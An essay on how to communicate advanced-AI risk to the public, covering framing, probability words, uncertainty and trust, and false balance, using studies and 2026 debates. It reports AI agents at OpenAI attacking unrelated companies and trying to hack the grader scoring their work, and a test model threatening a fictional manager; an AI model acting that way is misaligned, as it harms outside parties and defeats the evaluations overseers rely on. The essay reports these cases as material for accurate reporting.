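# Communicating the risks of advanced AI to the public: balance, expert credibility and proposals for a pause

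## What has to be communicated, and for what purpose

Scientists, companies, campaigners and governments now address the public about artificial intelligence (AI), often with opposite messages. Some warn that AI could end in catastrophe and want to pause its development. Others think such warnings distract from harms already under way, or from the good that AI can do. Communicating the risks of advanced AI means explaining this dispute to people with no training in the field, without leaving them more frightened or more reassured than the evidence warrants. The work borrows from health and climate communication but faces an extra difficulty, because nobody has observed the gravest risk and experts disagree widely about its size.

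### The basic terms

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building more capable ones. Unlike a chess engine, which only plays chess, a frontier model can draft a contract, write software and check a proof. The term refers to different systems from year to year, so a message that mentions the frontier should include a date.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most or all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, and some writers define it more strictly than others. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) uses a strict definition, AI that "substantially surpasses humans in all capacities", including economic, scientific and military ones. It was written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building such systems. Many lay readers have never come across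 the word. When MIRI launched an advertising campaign in November 2026, a forum user, rcc (2026), complained in *rcc's Shortform* that neither the video nor the website defined it. rcc guessed that many viewers would confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. No survey supports that guess, but a definition would take only one sentence.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe loss of human control over the future, though many people take it to mean only extinction. A 2024 survey of AI researchers, which Alexander (2026) describes in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A researcher who gave that outcome a 10 per cent chance may have been thinking of a world where people live under machines they cannot overrule. An editor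 who reports that answer as "AI will kill us all" leaves out the possibility of disempowerment.

### What is at stake

Existential risk is one of many AI risks to communicate. In *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked whether machines should flood the public's information channels with propaganda, take over all the jobs, and perhaps one day replace us. Other writers worry about teenagers who confide in chatbots, plagiarism, or the water that data centres use. Security is a more recent concern. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a retrospective on the 2025 book of the same name by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (So8res), recounts how AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, got loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other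 companies by July.

Even people who believe in AI's benefits tend to describe them more vaguely. The Future of Life Institute promised a "flourishing future" and a long "AI summer" without naming a disease or discovery. But there are concrete examples. Computers now predict the shapes of proteins far better than people can, and biologists use these predictions to study disease and design drugs. AI systems have also produced important new mathematics. Slowing AI down would delay some of these benefits too, and a fair message has to mention that.

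The items on the list also rest on different kinds of evidence. Investigators can examine a hacked company and count its losses, but the evidence for extinction risk consists only of argument, analogy and expert judgment. Campaigners and sceptics often treat the two together, which makes it hard for a listener to believe one and doubt the other.

### The public debate since 2023

Four moments shaped what most people have heard:

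- In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published its open letter, which asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months.
- In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority.
- In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence* (its own website gives the date as 22 September), which called for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that development will be safe and the public strongly supports it.
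- From September to December 2026 the subject became a live political issue in the United States, after a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a public warning, company leaders called for a coordinated slowdown, and a bipartisan safety bill stalled.

Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that had 170 million views when Smith (2026) reproduced it in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*. The replies fell into more than two camps. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, sees AI's harms as widespread and multiplying, but dismisses the "digital demon that kills us all". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treats extinction as a story the industry has imposed. Houser (2026), in *The Other AIs*, welcomes the new attention from lawmakers but complains that company leaders have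 profited from this sort of hype for years. Alexander calls such theories of a corporate plot clearly false, partly because researchers outside the companies are just as worried.

A writer who sorts everybody into "doomers" and "optimists" will misplace Houser, who wants regulation but distrusts the prophecy. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), written for the American broadcaster NPR, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies, though many people imagine only two sides.

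### Framing and salience

Framing means presenting the same thing with different wording or emphasis, which can change how people judge it. A butcher can label the same mince "80 per cent lean" or "20 per cent fat", and the first label makes it sound healthier. The 2023 letter called for a "pause". *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, an announcement from Mila, the Quebec institute founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, says the signatories asked labs to "halt" training. Both words fit a six-month stop, but "halt" sounds more final.

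Salience is how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. A commuter may tell every pollster that the broken bus shelter should be mended, but vote on taxes and schools. Opinion about AI has been similar. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people surveyed in five countries in June 2025 ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. The events of 2026 have surely changed this, but in late November *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (Wiblin, 2026) still found that large majorities think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that it "isn't yet extremely important to them".

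A communicator can therefore change what people think about AI and, separately, how much they care about it. Whether to attempt either depends on the message's purpose.

### To inform or to persuade

Before drafting anything, a communicator has to decide whether the audience should come away understanding a question or holding a particular answer to it.

The best-known case for aiming at understanding rather than persuasion is *Five rules for evidence communication*, which Blastland, Freeman and colleagues at the University of Cambridge published in Nature in 2020. Researchers are often advised to be persuasive, be engaging and tell stories. Blastland and colleagues concede that this approach "often works", but warn that "it comes with danger". They aim instead for communications that "do not lead people to a particular decision" and that help them grasp what scientists know. The maths magazine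 Plus lists the five rules: inform rather than persuade; offer balance, but not false balance (equal weight for views with unequal evidence behind them); disclose uncertainties; state how good the evidence is; and inoculate people against misinformation by warning them about misleading claims before they meet them.

The rules broke with earlier advice. In *No attempts at persuasion, just plain honest information*, Egger compares them with tips that New Scientist ran in 2009, which recommended improvisation, marketing, dramatisation and a good story. Egger also recalls media trainers who gave similar advice, telling scientists not to worry if what they said was not entirely correct.

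The argument for the stricter standard is mostly about trust. In a companion article for the Guardian, Spiegelhalter, Freeman and colleagues (2020) described a public that heard some scientists call lockdown too severe while others warned against relaxing it. They advised looking for honesty, competence and a willingness to give all the facts. Someone who reads both Coxon and Grossman is in the same position. If every fact a speaker offers supports the same conclusion, the listener cannot tell whether the evidence is one-sided or the speaker has left some of it out. In a passage that Curry (2020) reprinted, the Cambridge group also asked whether pandemic experts had been open about unknowns, inconvenient data, conflicts of interest and their own values. The question about conflicts of interest is particularly relevant to AI, since many of the people who know most about frontier models work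 for the companies that sell them.

Curry, a climate scientist and long-standing critic of mainstream climate warnings, welcomed the rules as an antidote to "propaganda". One blog post proves little, but hers fits the finding, which Plus also reports, that people trust balanced information more. None of this research is about AI, though, and people may trust a message without changing their views.

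That last possibility worries people who want to mobilise the public. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elected governments respond to what voters demand, but that officials and organised interests settle an issue without the voters when it gets little public attention. They expect the technology lobby to win such a contest in the United States. They point to the civil rights, climate and gun rights movements, which all forced their issues onto the political agenda, and to a count of nearly 300 American interest groups credited with a measurable policy result since 1945. The count would be more informative alongside the number of groups that tried and failed. Wiblin adds that politicians are afraid of being blamed for a disaster, especially one they were warned about.

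For years, people working on AI safety mostly kept away from the public. *The AI safety movement needs normies*, published by the news site Transformer, describes a field that talked privately to researchers, executives and policymakers, for strategic reasons that seemed good at the time. People in the field worried that advocacy would simplify the issues, and that a mobilized public might demand clumsy laws or move in directions nobody could control.

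In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) writes that she thinks involving the public is not very dangerous. Some people around her, she says, think of the public as a "wild and crazy god" that one could awaken, with unpredictable results. Grace has led large surveys of AI researchers, including the 2024 one, but this piece is a list of opinions that she calls "very quickly written", and it reports no data.

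Two other judgments in her essay support this one. Grace holds that under-regulating AI would do vastly more harm than over-regulating it, and that badly designed rules would very often just slow development by accident, which she considers a small loss. She also doubts that a stop would last for an extremely long time, and compares refusing one for that reason to being on fire and refusing water for fear of never getting warm again. If she is right about both, a crude public demand for caution can do little harm.

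Both judgments are open to dispute. Grossman would deny that the catastrophe Grace weighs against delay is real, and without it a delay would mainly mean lost cures and income. Bad rules might also have effects other than delay, such as pushing the work into secrecy or into countries with weaker oversight. The record on restarting paused technologies is mixed. The Future of Life Institute's examples of technologies that society has paused include human cloning, which has stayed off limits for decades, and gain-of-function research, which makes viruses or bacteria more dangerous to study them. The US government stopped funding some of that research in 2014 and allowed the funding again in 2017. Grace could fairly reply that human cloning never had anything like AI's commercial appeal, and that most people are still glad it stopped.

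Grace gives a reason to involve the public, but accepting it doesn't settle whether to inform people or persuade them. Blastland and colleagues advise on what to tell people, and their advice conflicts with Grace's aim only where a partial or unrepresentative account would move people further than a full one. Trippenbach and colleagues, who favour stories of present-day harm, acknowledge that a vivid case such as a suicide linked to a chatbot can make people think such deaths are more common than they are. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) flatly denies that AI will exterminate humanity, yet thinks the notion may help the movement against big technology companies. Merchant doesn't suggest that anyone should spread the idea, but a campaigner who cared only about gaining recruits would have no reason to correct it.

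### What counts as success

In the announcement quoted by rcc, MIRI's chief executive said the November campaign existed "so people can see what they're being signed up for" and say no. Understanding and refusal are separate results, and a communicator would look for different evidence of each.

| Aim | What to check afterwards | How a good result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Can people explain what superintelligence means and what experts dispute? | They may understand it well and still not care |
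| Concern | Are people more worried, or less, than before? | A false claim can raise worry as well as a true one |
| Policy support | Do more people back a stated proposal? | They may like the word "pause" and not know the terms |
| Action | Did people write to a representative, join a group or change their vote? | A few committed people may account for most of it |

Success on one row does not bring success on the next. Trippenbach and colleagues cite polls in which concern about losing control of AI held steady at around 60 per cent during years when hardly anyone searched the web for "AI regulation". Communicators also cannot always keep the rows separate. Smith openly tried to make sceptics "properly scared", but concern can also rise unintentionally. Gardels (2026) argues in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* that admitting the danger makes people more anxious.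 By the Cambridge standard, this added anxiety is not a failure if the admission was accurate.

Helping people understand a policy can make them less likely to support it. Suppose a woman who likes the idea of a pause reads a careful account of one proposal, learns what it would stop and for how long, and decides against it. A teacher or reporter who wanted to inform her has succeeded, but a campaigner has lost a supporter. Writers who are unsure of their purpose can ask themselves whether her decision would disappoint them. If it would, they are trying to persuade, which is legitimate, but they should tell their readers so.

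## Stating risks and benefits without exaggerating or playing them down

Campaigners need to be as accurate as teachers. Even a true sentence about AI risk can mislead if the writer leaves out something readers need to judge it, such as a date, a condition or the word "test".

### Five questions for a single claim

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for slower AI development, partly because AI agents at OpenAI had hacked other companies. Anyone who retells his warning can check their version against five questions.

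| Question | Answer in Amodei's warning |
|---|---|
| What has happened? | A swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their work. They hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. |
| What does the speaker forecast? | A more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. |
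| Over what period? | In 6 to 12 months, which means between March and September 2027. |
| On what condition? | AI keeps improving quickly, and the agents remain as prone to pursue aims that nobody gave them. |
| What can people dispute? | Whether the episode reveals a general danger or one company's failure. Amodei thinks the danger is general, because milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. |

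Amodei separates the observation from the forecast, which he introduces as "my worry". He made a similar distinction in June in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he treated the risk of cyberattacks as demonstrated, wrote that biological risks "may soon follow", and thought serious risks from AI acting on its own might not be far behind. A reporter who described all three as things AI already does would be wrong about the last two.

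The condition is easy to cut for length, but Amodei's readers learn from it that developers could prevent the damage. Without it, the warning becomes a prediction that the damage will happen.

A statement about risk also needs to define the event. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, discuss a sentence from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, which called "a large abrupt transition" in an ocean current very unlikely. Readers can disagree about that sentence because they understand "very unlikely" differently, or because they have different changes in mind. Readers may likewise understand "AI catastrophe" to mean different events.

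In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei defined the AI he was worried about. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, praised his sober approach but complained that the essay later loses the distinction between this "Powerful AI" and ordinary "Boring AI". Someone who reads only an excerpt could conclude that a spelling checker needs the same controls as powerful AI. The essay is 38 pages long, so most people who encounter it will see only an excerpt, and whoever chooses the excerpt should include the definition.

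### A test for sensationalism

Sensationalism means making a risk seem more certain, closer or more vivid than the evidence supports. An editor can check whether a draft sounds more certain than its source, makes the danger seem closer than the source does, or describes something that nobody has observed or forecast. The headline "AI will seize the internet next year, says Anthropic boss" overstates the certainty, because Amodei wrote "could". An editor can reverse the same checks to see whether a draft plays a risk down.

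A message can pass this test and still be alarming. Amodei's botnet forecast would frighten many people, and so would an accurate report of it. His warning against "doomerism" in the January essay is less precise, because he uses the word both for the belief that doom is inevitable and for thinking about AI risk "in a quasi-religious way". He recalls sensational voices in 2023 and 2024 that called for extreme action without the evidence to justify it. But someone can think a catastrophe is probable, though not inevitable, and calmly explain why. Whether they are sensationalising doesn't depend on whether their estimate is right.

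The most common mistake is probably presenting the worst case as the expected case. In a study of how people react to forecasts, some participants read that the sea would rise about 4 feet in a century, but perhaps as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. A journalist who reported only the 7-foot figure would mislead readers, even though the figure came from the forecast. AI forecasts seldom include a middle estimate, but a writer can at least tell readers when a scenario is the worst case.

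Writers also report behaviour in tests as if it had happened in ordinary use. Suppose a company puts a model in a fictional office and the model threatens a fictional manager. "AI threatens manager" is a bad summary, because the result shows what the model will do in that setting, not how often it threatens real people. "It was only a test" can be just as bad, because behaviour in a test can have real effects. OpenAI's agents hacked real companies while a grader was evaluating their work.

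Forecasts without dates, which usually say "soon", can never be proved wrong. Amodei wrote in January that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, "although it could also be considerably further out". A quotation that stops before "although" changes his meaning. Calendar dates are safer than intervals, because "within a year" will mean a different period to someone who reads the article in 2028.

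Film imagery is harder to judge. Amodei objects to language reminiscent of science fiction, but opens the January essay with a scene from the film *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. The June essay opens with Treebeard, the slow-moving tree of *The Lord of the Rings*, who stands for legislatures. Neither image depicts the danger, whereas a metal skull with red eyes beside a story about hacked servers suggests a kind of harm that the story doesn't contain.

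False reassurance often comes from citing limits that AI has since overcome. According to Amodei, AI models could hardly write a sensible line of code in 2022, but by June 2026 they were writing most of the software at the leading AI companies. He also recalls that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant cyberattacks. A columnist who writes in December 2026 that AI "can't do anything by itself" is describing those older models. Any claim about what AI can't do needs a date and the name of a system. A sceptic could make a better case by arguing that the agents did little damage, or that AI may help defenders.

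### What people hear in "unlikely"

The IPCC defines each of its probability words as a numerical range. "Likely" means more than 66 per cent, "very likely" more than 90, "unlikely" less than 33 and "very unlikely" less than 10. Budescu and colleagues tested whether readers understand the words that way. They paid 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community to read 13 sentences, most taken directly from an IPCC report, and estimate the probability the authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences. A second could consult the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each word, with one group shown the official range and the other a narrower one.

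Among people who saw no numbers in the sentences, the median interpretation of both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" was 33 per cent. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70 per cent. When numbers appeared beside the words, the median dropped to 24 per cent for "unlikely" and 17 per cent for "very unlikely".

Some of the test sentences were awkward. One called it very unlikely that heatwaves "will not continue to become more frequent", a double negative that could confuse anybody. But the researchers found no systematic differences among sentences that used the same term. The pattern also held in a much larger study, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016), which summarises almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the words as closer to 50 per cent than the authors intended. Fordham University,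 where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority put "very likely" at around 70 per cent.

Cautious wording can exaggerate small risks and play down large ones. A scientist who thinks an AI disaster has a 5 per cent chance, and calls it "very unlikely", may leave people thinking the chance is one in three. Another who is 95 per cent sure that AI will disrupt an industry, and calls that "very likely", will seem to be hedging. *Verbal probabilities* points out that people's readings also shift with how severe or memorable the outcome is, so the exact figures can't be assumed to apply to AI, especially to extinction.

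Experts are no more consistent in how they interpret words like "likely". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) found that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less. One thought it meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. That forecaster may well have considered 8 in 100 a lot because avalanches kill people. AI researchers who talk about a "high" risk of catastrophe may be reasoning in the same way.

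Quoting several people can exaggerate a risk. Strueder and Windschitl describe research by Mislavsky and Gaertig in which people who heard two advisers each call something "rather likely" often ended up more confident than either adviser. This happened less when both advisers gave a figure such as 70 per cent.

Budescu recommends printing the word and the number together, as in "unlikely (10 to 30 per cent)". In the Illinois experiment, this only reduced the share of best estimates that fell outside the official ranges from 53 to 41 per cent. Budescu and colleagues also want the precision of a message to match the precision of the evidence, which rules out "12.4 per cent" for a risk estimated by intuition.

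### Ranges, hedges and trust

Many scientists and officials expect to lose the public's trust if they admit uncertainty. The best evidence on this is *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), from the same Cambridge group that advised communicators to inform rather than persuade. The researchers ran four online experiments with 4,249 people in total and a fifth on the BBC News website.

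In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about British unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some read only a figure, for example 1,484,000 unemployed. Others also got a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. Instead of the range, a third group got a sentence saying that there was "some uncertainty" and that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, trust in the number averaged 4.52 for the plain figure, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the drop with the sentence was statistically significant.

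In later experiments, doubling or halving the range made little difference. Writing "an estimated 116,000" did not lower trust, but only because people didn't notice that it expressed uncertainty. A range alone reduced trust in the number, but a range with a central figure did better. An experiment on the contested subject of migration, with 1,050 people chosen to resemble the British population, again found that only the explicit verbal statement lowered trust in the figure. People hostile to immigration trusted all the figures less, but reacted to the uncertainty as everyone else did.

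In the four experiments combined, giving a range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a verbal statement of uncertainty reduced it by 0.55. The range had practically no effect on trust in the people behind the number (0.03), and the statement had a small one (0.21). On the BBC website, 1,531 readers saw an unemployment rate of 3.9 per cent with or without the range "between 3.7% and 4.1%", and trust didn't differ detectably between the two groups. Those readers had volunteered, and about three-quarters were men. Admitting uncertainty didn't significantly raise trust in any of the studies, so the argument for ranges is that they are honest about uncertainty and reduce trust very little.

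In a 2023 follow-up, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues also found that vaguely admitting uncertainty lowers trust in the information more than giving a range does. They advise communicators not to replace a known range with a phrase like "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

All of this concerns facts about the present, such as how many people have jobs. Most claims about AI risk concern the future, and van der Bles and colleagues warn that people may struggle more with those. In the sea-level study, described in Stanford University's *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019), Lauren Howe, Jon Krosnick and three colleagues gave forecasts to 1,174 American adults. Adding both a best and a worst case to the central forecast raised the share of people with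 high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points. When the researchers also told people that storm surges could make the effects worse in unpredictable ways, the share fell to 4.9 points below its level for the central forecast alone.

That second result is a problem for anyone writing about AI, because much of the uncertainty about AI is of the storm-surge kind. Leaving it out would protect the writer's credibility but make the account less truthful. Writers can, however, choose how to express it. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, ran 11 studies with 4,806 people. Participants rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but did not dislike ranges, numerical probabilities or statements that one event was more likely than another. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) found that forecasts with a range around them were, if anything, more persuasive.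 "Nobody has measured how often agents do this outside tests" therefore seems better than "we're not really sure", and is more informative. Budescu and colleagues likewise advise naming the source of the uncertainty, such as missing data or a poorly understood process, and saying whether research could reduce it.

Disagreement among experts is a separate problem. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, report that people often react badly to it, and that conflicting messages about red meat and cancer lowered trust in scientists. AI researchers disagree about AI's risks far more than scientists disagree about red meat and cancer, and a communicator can't hide their disagreement.

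Gretton and Mastroianni also recommend looking beyond the first reaction. They cite a randomised trial described by Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. Participants heard a certain or an uncertain version of a government announcement about how well a COVID-19 vaccine worked, then learned that it worked less well than announced. Trust generally fell, but less among people who had heard the uncertain version. Someone who promises that AI will cause a disaster by 2027, or that it won't, also risks losing more trust if they turn out to be wrong.

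### Whether to open with the benefits

Amodei began both the September essay and its sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), with medicine and turned to the risks afterwards. In the first, he wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he had survived an early-stage cancer. In the second, he described his start as a biologist looking for treatments.

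In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says the most frustrating thing about Amodei's essays is that Amodei feels obliged to start with AI's great potential and with how well things will go if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei "doesn't try to argue with this so much as assert it". Mowshowitz grants that careless developers can make the risks much worse and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but disputes Amodei's further claim that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify racing to build the technology he warns about.

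Amodei asserts that the benefits will be enormous and that good work can contain the dangers. He links to an earlier essay in which he argued at length for the benefits. But a frightened reader cares more about whether the dangers can be contained, and hopes of a cancer cure are no evidence that they can.

People tend not to judge a technology's risks and benefits separately. Psychologists have repeatedly found that people who think a technology is useful also think it is safe, and vice versa. In one early study, described in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, people rated nuclear power as very risky and of little benefit, and antibiotics as the opposite. The usual explanation is the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risks and benefits from one general feeling about the technology. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*,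 found the same link in several areas of life, though its strength depended on people's capacity for reflection. Most of this evidence is correlational, but *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a review for the European Food Safety Authority, cites preliminary data from Alhakami and Slovic in which telling people about the benefits of various technologies lowered the risk they perceived.

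If the same is true of AI, a warning that opens with cures will seem milder than the same warning without them, although the reader has learned nothing new about the danger. It may also sound like a sales pitch when it comes from the head of an AI company. Frazier advises some scepticism about Amodei because Anthropic's value is soaring. But opening with cures also makes clear what people could lose if AI is delayed, and an audience that likes technology may listen longer to somebody who likes it too.

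Opening with the risk tells people immediately what the message is about, which matters in a thirty-second clip. But listeners may assume the speaker opposes AI, and the affect heuristic may then lead them to underestimate the benefits.

A short message about a danger probably works better if it states the risk first and then one specific benefit, checked against the same five questions. The claim "AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years" gives a time period but no condition and no supporting observation. Protein prediction needs much less defence because biologists already use it.

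### One risk, written three ways

Here is an invented sensational paragraph about the OpenAI episode:

> AI has gone rogue. A swarm of machines broke out of OpenAI and hunted down its victims across the web, just like Skynet. Experts say AI will soon seize the entire internet and wipe out hundreds of billions of dollars. Nobody can stop it.

And an invented dismissive one:

> There's nothing to worry about. A few chatbots misbehaved in a lab experiment and nobody lost a penny. AI is glorified autocomplete and can't plan anything. An internet takeover is very unlikely, and the people warning about it are just hyping their products.

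| Words | Fault |
|---|---|
| "AI has gone rogue" | Turns one company's agents into AI in general |
| "hunted down its victims", "Skynet" | Borrows the murderous computer of the *Terminator* films for an episode that hurt nobody |
| "Experts say" | Hides that the forecast comes from one man, who runs an AI company |
| "will soon seize" | Tells a worst case as the expected case and gives no date |
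| "Nobody can stop it" | Drops the condition, and contradicts Amodei, who thinks developers can |
| "in a lab experiment" | Leaves out that the agents attacked real companies |
| "nobody lost a penny" | Turns minimal damage into none |
| "glorified autocomplete" | Relies on the limits of older models |
| "very unlikely" | Gives no number or source, and some readers will hear one chance in three |
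| "just hyping their products" | Offers a motive instead of an answer |

An accurate version could run like this:

In mid-2026, AI agents at OpenAI attacked other companies' computers, which had nothing to do with their task. They hurt nobody and did little economic damage. In September Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, warned that if AI keeps improving quickly and developers don't correct this kind of behaviour, by September 2027 a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no probability. The episode may have been one company's failure, but Amodei says milder episodes have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic. He also expects AI to be one of the best defences against such attacks.

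This version is more than twice as long as either of the others, and a caption or radio bulletin may have room for only two sentences. The writer can then drop the defensive uses of AI and the other incidents, but should keep the small damage, the date, the condition and Amodei's name. If he is named, people at least know they are hearing one man's forecast and can look for someone who disagrees.

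## Including counterarguments without creating false balance

Few readers will look for someone who disagrees with Amodei, so the writer has to decide how much of the disagreement to include and in what form.

### Five ways to treat an objection

Suppose the message is Amodei's botnet warning, and the objection is that defenders will have AI too.

| Form | What the audience gets |
|---|---|
| One-sided message | The warning alone |
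| Two-sided message without a reply | The warning, then "but defenders will have AI too" |
| Two-sided message with a reply | The same, then "but defenders must close every hole, and an attacker needs only one" |
| Equal-time debate | Ten minutes for somebody who expects the takeover and ten for somebody who doesn't |
| Coverage weighted by evidence | Both people, plus an account of what evidence each has and how many experts agree with them |

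A single speaker can produce any of the first three formats, but the last two usually need an editor to choose the speakers. Researchers have mostly studied the two groups separately. Studies of two-sided messages measure whether the audience comes to accept the speaker's view, while studies of balanced reporting measure what the audience believes about the experts. A format can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

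### False balance in climate reporting

The standard example of false balance is American press coverage of climate change. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) sampled 636 of the 3,543 news articles on global warming that four leading newspapers published between 1988 and 2002, and reported the results in *Balance as bias*. Of the 340 articles on whether humans were contributing to the warming, 53 per cent gave "roughly equal attention" to human causes and to purely natural ones. Another 35 per cent presented both views but emphasised human causes, which was closest to what scientists thought. The rest were split almost evenly between articles that stressed doubts about the human contribution and articles that left those doubts out.

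According to Boykoff and Boykoff, reporters quote an opponent of a scientific claim because few of them have the time or training to check it, not because they are taking sides. Interested parties knew this. An industry plan leaked in 1998 was to recruit scientists who doubted the danger of climate change and train them in public relations. It included a media budget of $600,000, and one measure of its success was to be the share of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

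The same study found that 78 per cent of 367 articles on what to do about warming gave similar attention to cautious or voluntary measures and to urgent or mandatory ones. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, because they thought scientists agreed that governments had to act. Inkstain's blog post *Boykoff revisited* (2008) accepted that false balance was a real problem but objected that they had confused scientific findings with what ought to be done. That objection seems right, because physics can show that carbon dioxide warms the planet, but the choice between a tax and a voluntary scheme also depends on costs and on what people value. Boykoff and Boykoff themselves quote the journalist Ross Gelbspan, who thought equal weight was a proper check on bias in political stories but caused problems in scientific ones.

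Their figures are now old. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* examined 4,856 newspaper articles published in five countries between 2005 and 2019. According to Cosmos' *Media coverage of climate change is becoming less biased*, the coverage had become more accurate, and McAllister, one of the researchers, complained that people still cite the 2004 paper as evidence of persistent bias. Pielke argues in *Climate journalism is broken* that editors have gone too far the other way. He thinks the idea of "balance as bias" has driven certain voices out of the established media, so that climate stories typically contain no differences of opinion.

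### Two quotations against a count

The usual remedy for false balance, adopted by the BBC and other news organisations, is to quote both sides and then tell the audience where most experts stand. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion*, tested whether this works even when people know exactly how many experts are on each side.

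In three experiments, almost 800 people saw the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews for each of ten unnamed films, and estimated each film's overall score on a review website. Critics had praised five of the films and were lukewarm or divided about the other five. Some participants saw only the counts. Others were also shown an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. Those shown the excerpts distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. The difference was modest in the first two experiments (about 0.3 standard deviations) and larger in the third (0.59), where participants had to rate each excerpt and so presumably read it.

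A fourth experiment, with 393 people, used the opinions of a real panel of economists on four statements. The panel had largely agreed on two of them. For example, 93 per cent thought a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars, and 2 per cent disagreed. The panel had split on the other two. For example, 38 per cent agreed that a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs, and 36 per cent disagreed. Every participant saw the percentages for one statement, and some also read a comment from an economist on each side.

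When the economists largely agreed, reading the pair of comments made people think there was much less agreement and less willing to say that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy. The comments made little difference when the economists were divided. People were also somewhat more willing to let the experts guide policy if they read the supporter's comment before the opponent's.

Koehler offers several possible explanations. People may find it hard to discount a quotation, even when they know that an editor chose it because it was unusual. Two opposed quotations may make readers think that opinion is evenly split, or leave them with an impression of conflict. None of the experiments was designed to show which explanation is right.

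Imundo (2021) found a similar pattern for climate change in three experiments. Presenting a contrarian view made people think there was less agreement among experts, even when the consensus view appeared beside it and whatever the contrarian's expertise. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* explains that a reminder of the broader consensus helped by reducing the weight people gave to the contrarian. An explicit sentence about where experts stand is therefore worth including, although Koehler's results suggest it won't fully undo the effect of two vivid quotations.

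### Where AI differs from climate change

About 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. AI researchers have no such agreement about existential risk. In the survey that Grace led, the median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean 16 per cent. In this respect the question is more like the minimum wage, which divides economists, than the carbon tax, which most of them support. An editor can therefore quote one worried researcher and one unworried researcher without hiding a consensus. Leaving out either the sceptics or the people who are worried to avoid false balance applies a rule from climate reporting to a subject it doesn't fit.

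A debate about AI can also mislead if producers, who like contrast, invite one guest who is sure that AI will kill everybody and another who is sure that it won't. Neither resembles a researcher who thinks the chance is 5 per cent. Koehler's film experiments suggest that viewers would come away thinking the experts were more polarised than they are. But choosing only moderate guests has a drawback too, because participants who read two typical reviews instead of the two extremes saw more agreement among the critics than people who had read no reviews. A producer who can't find room for a third guest can at least have the presenter describe the range of expert opinion.

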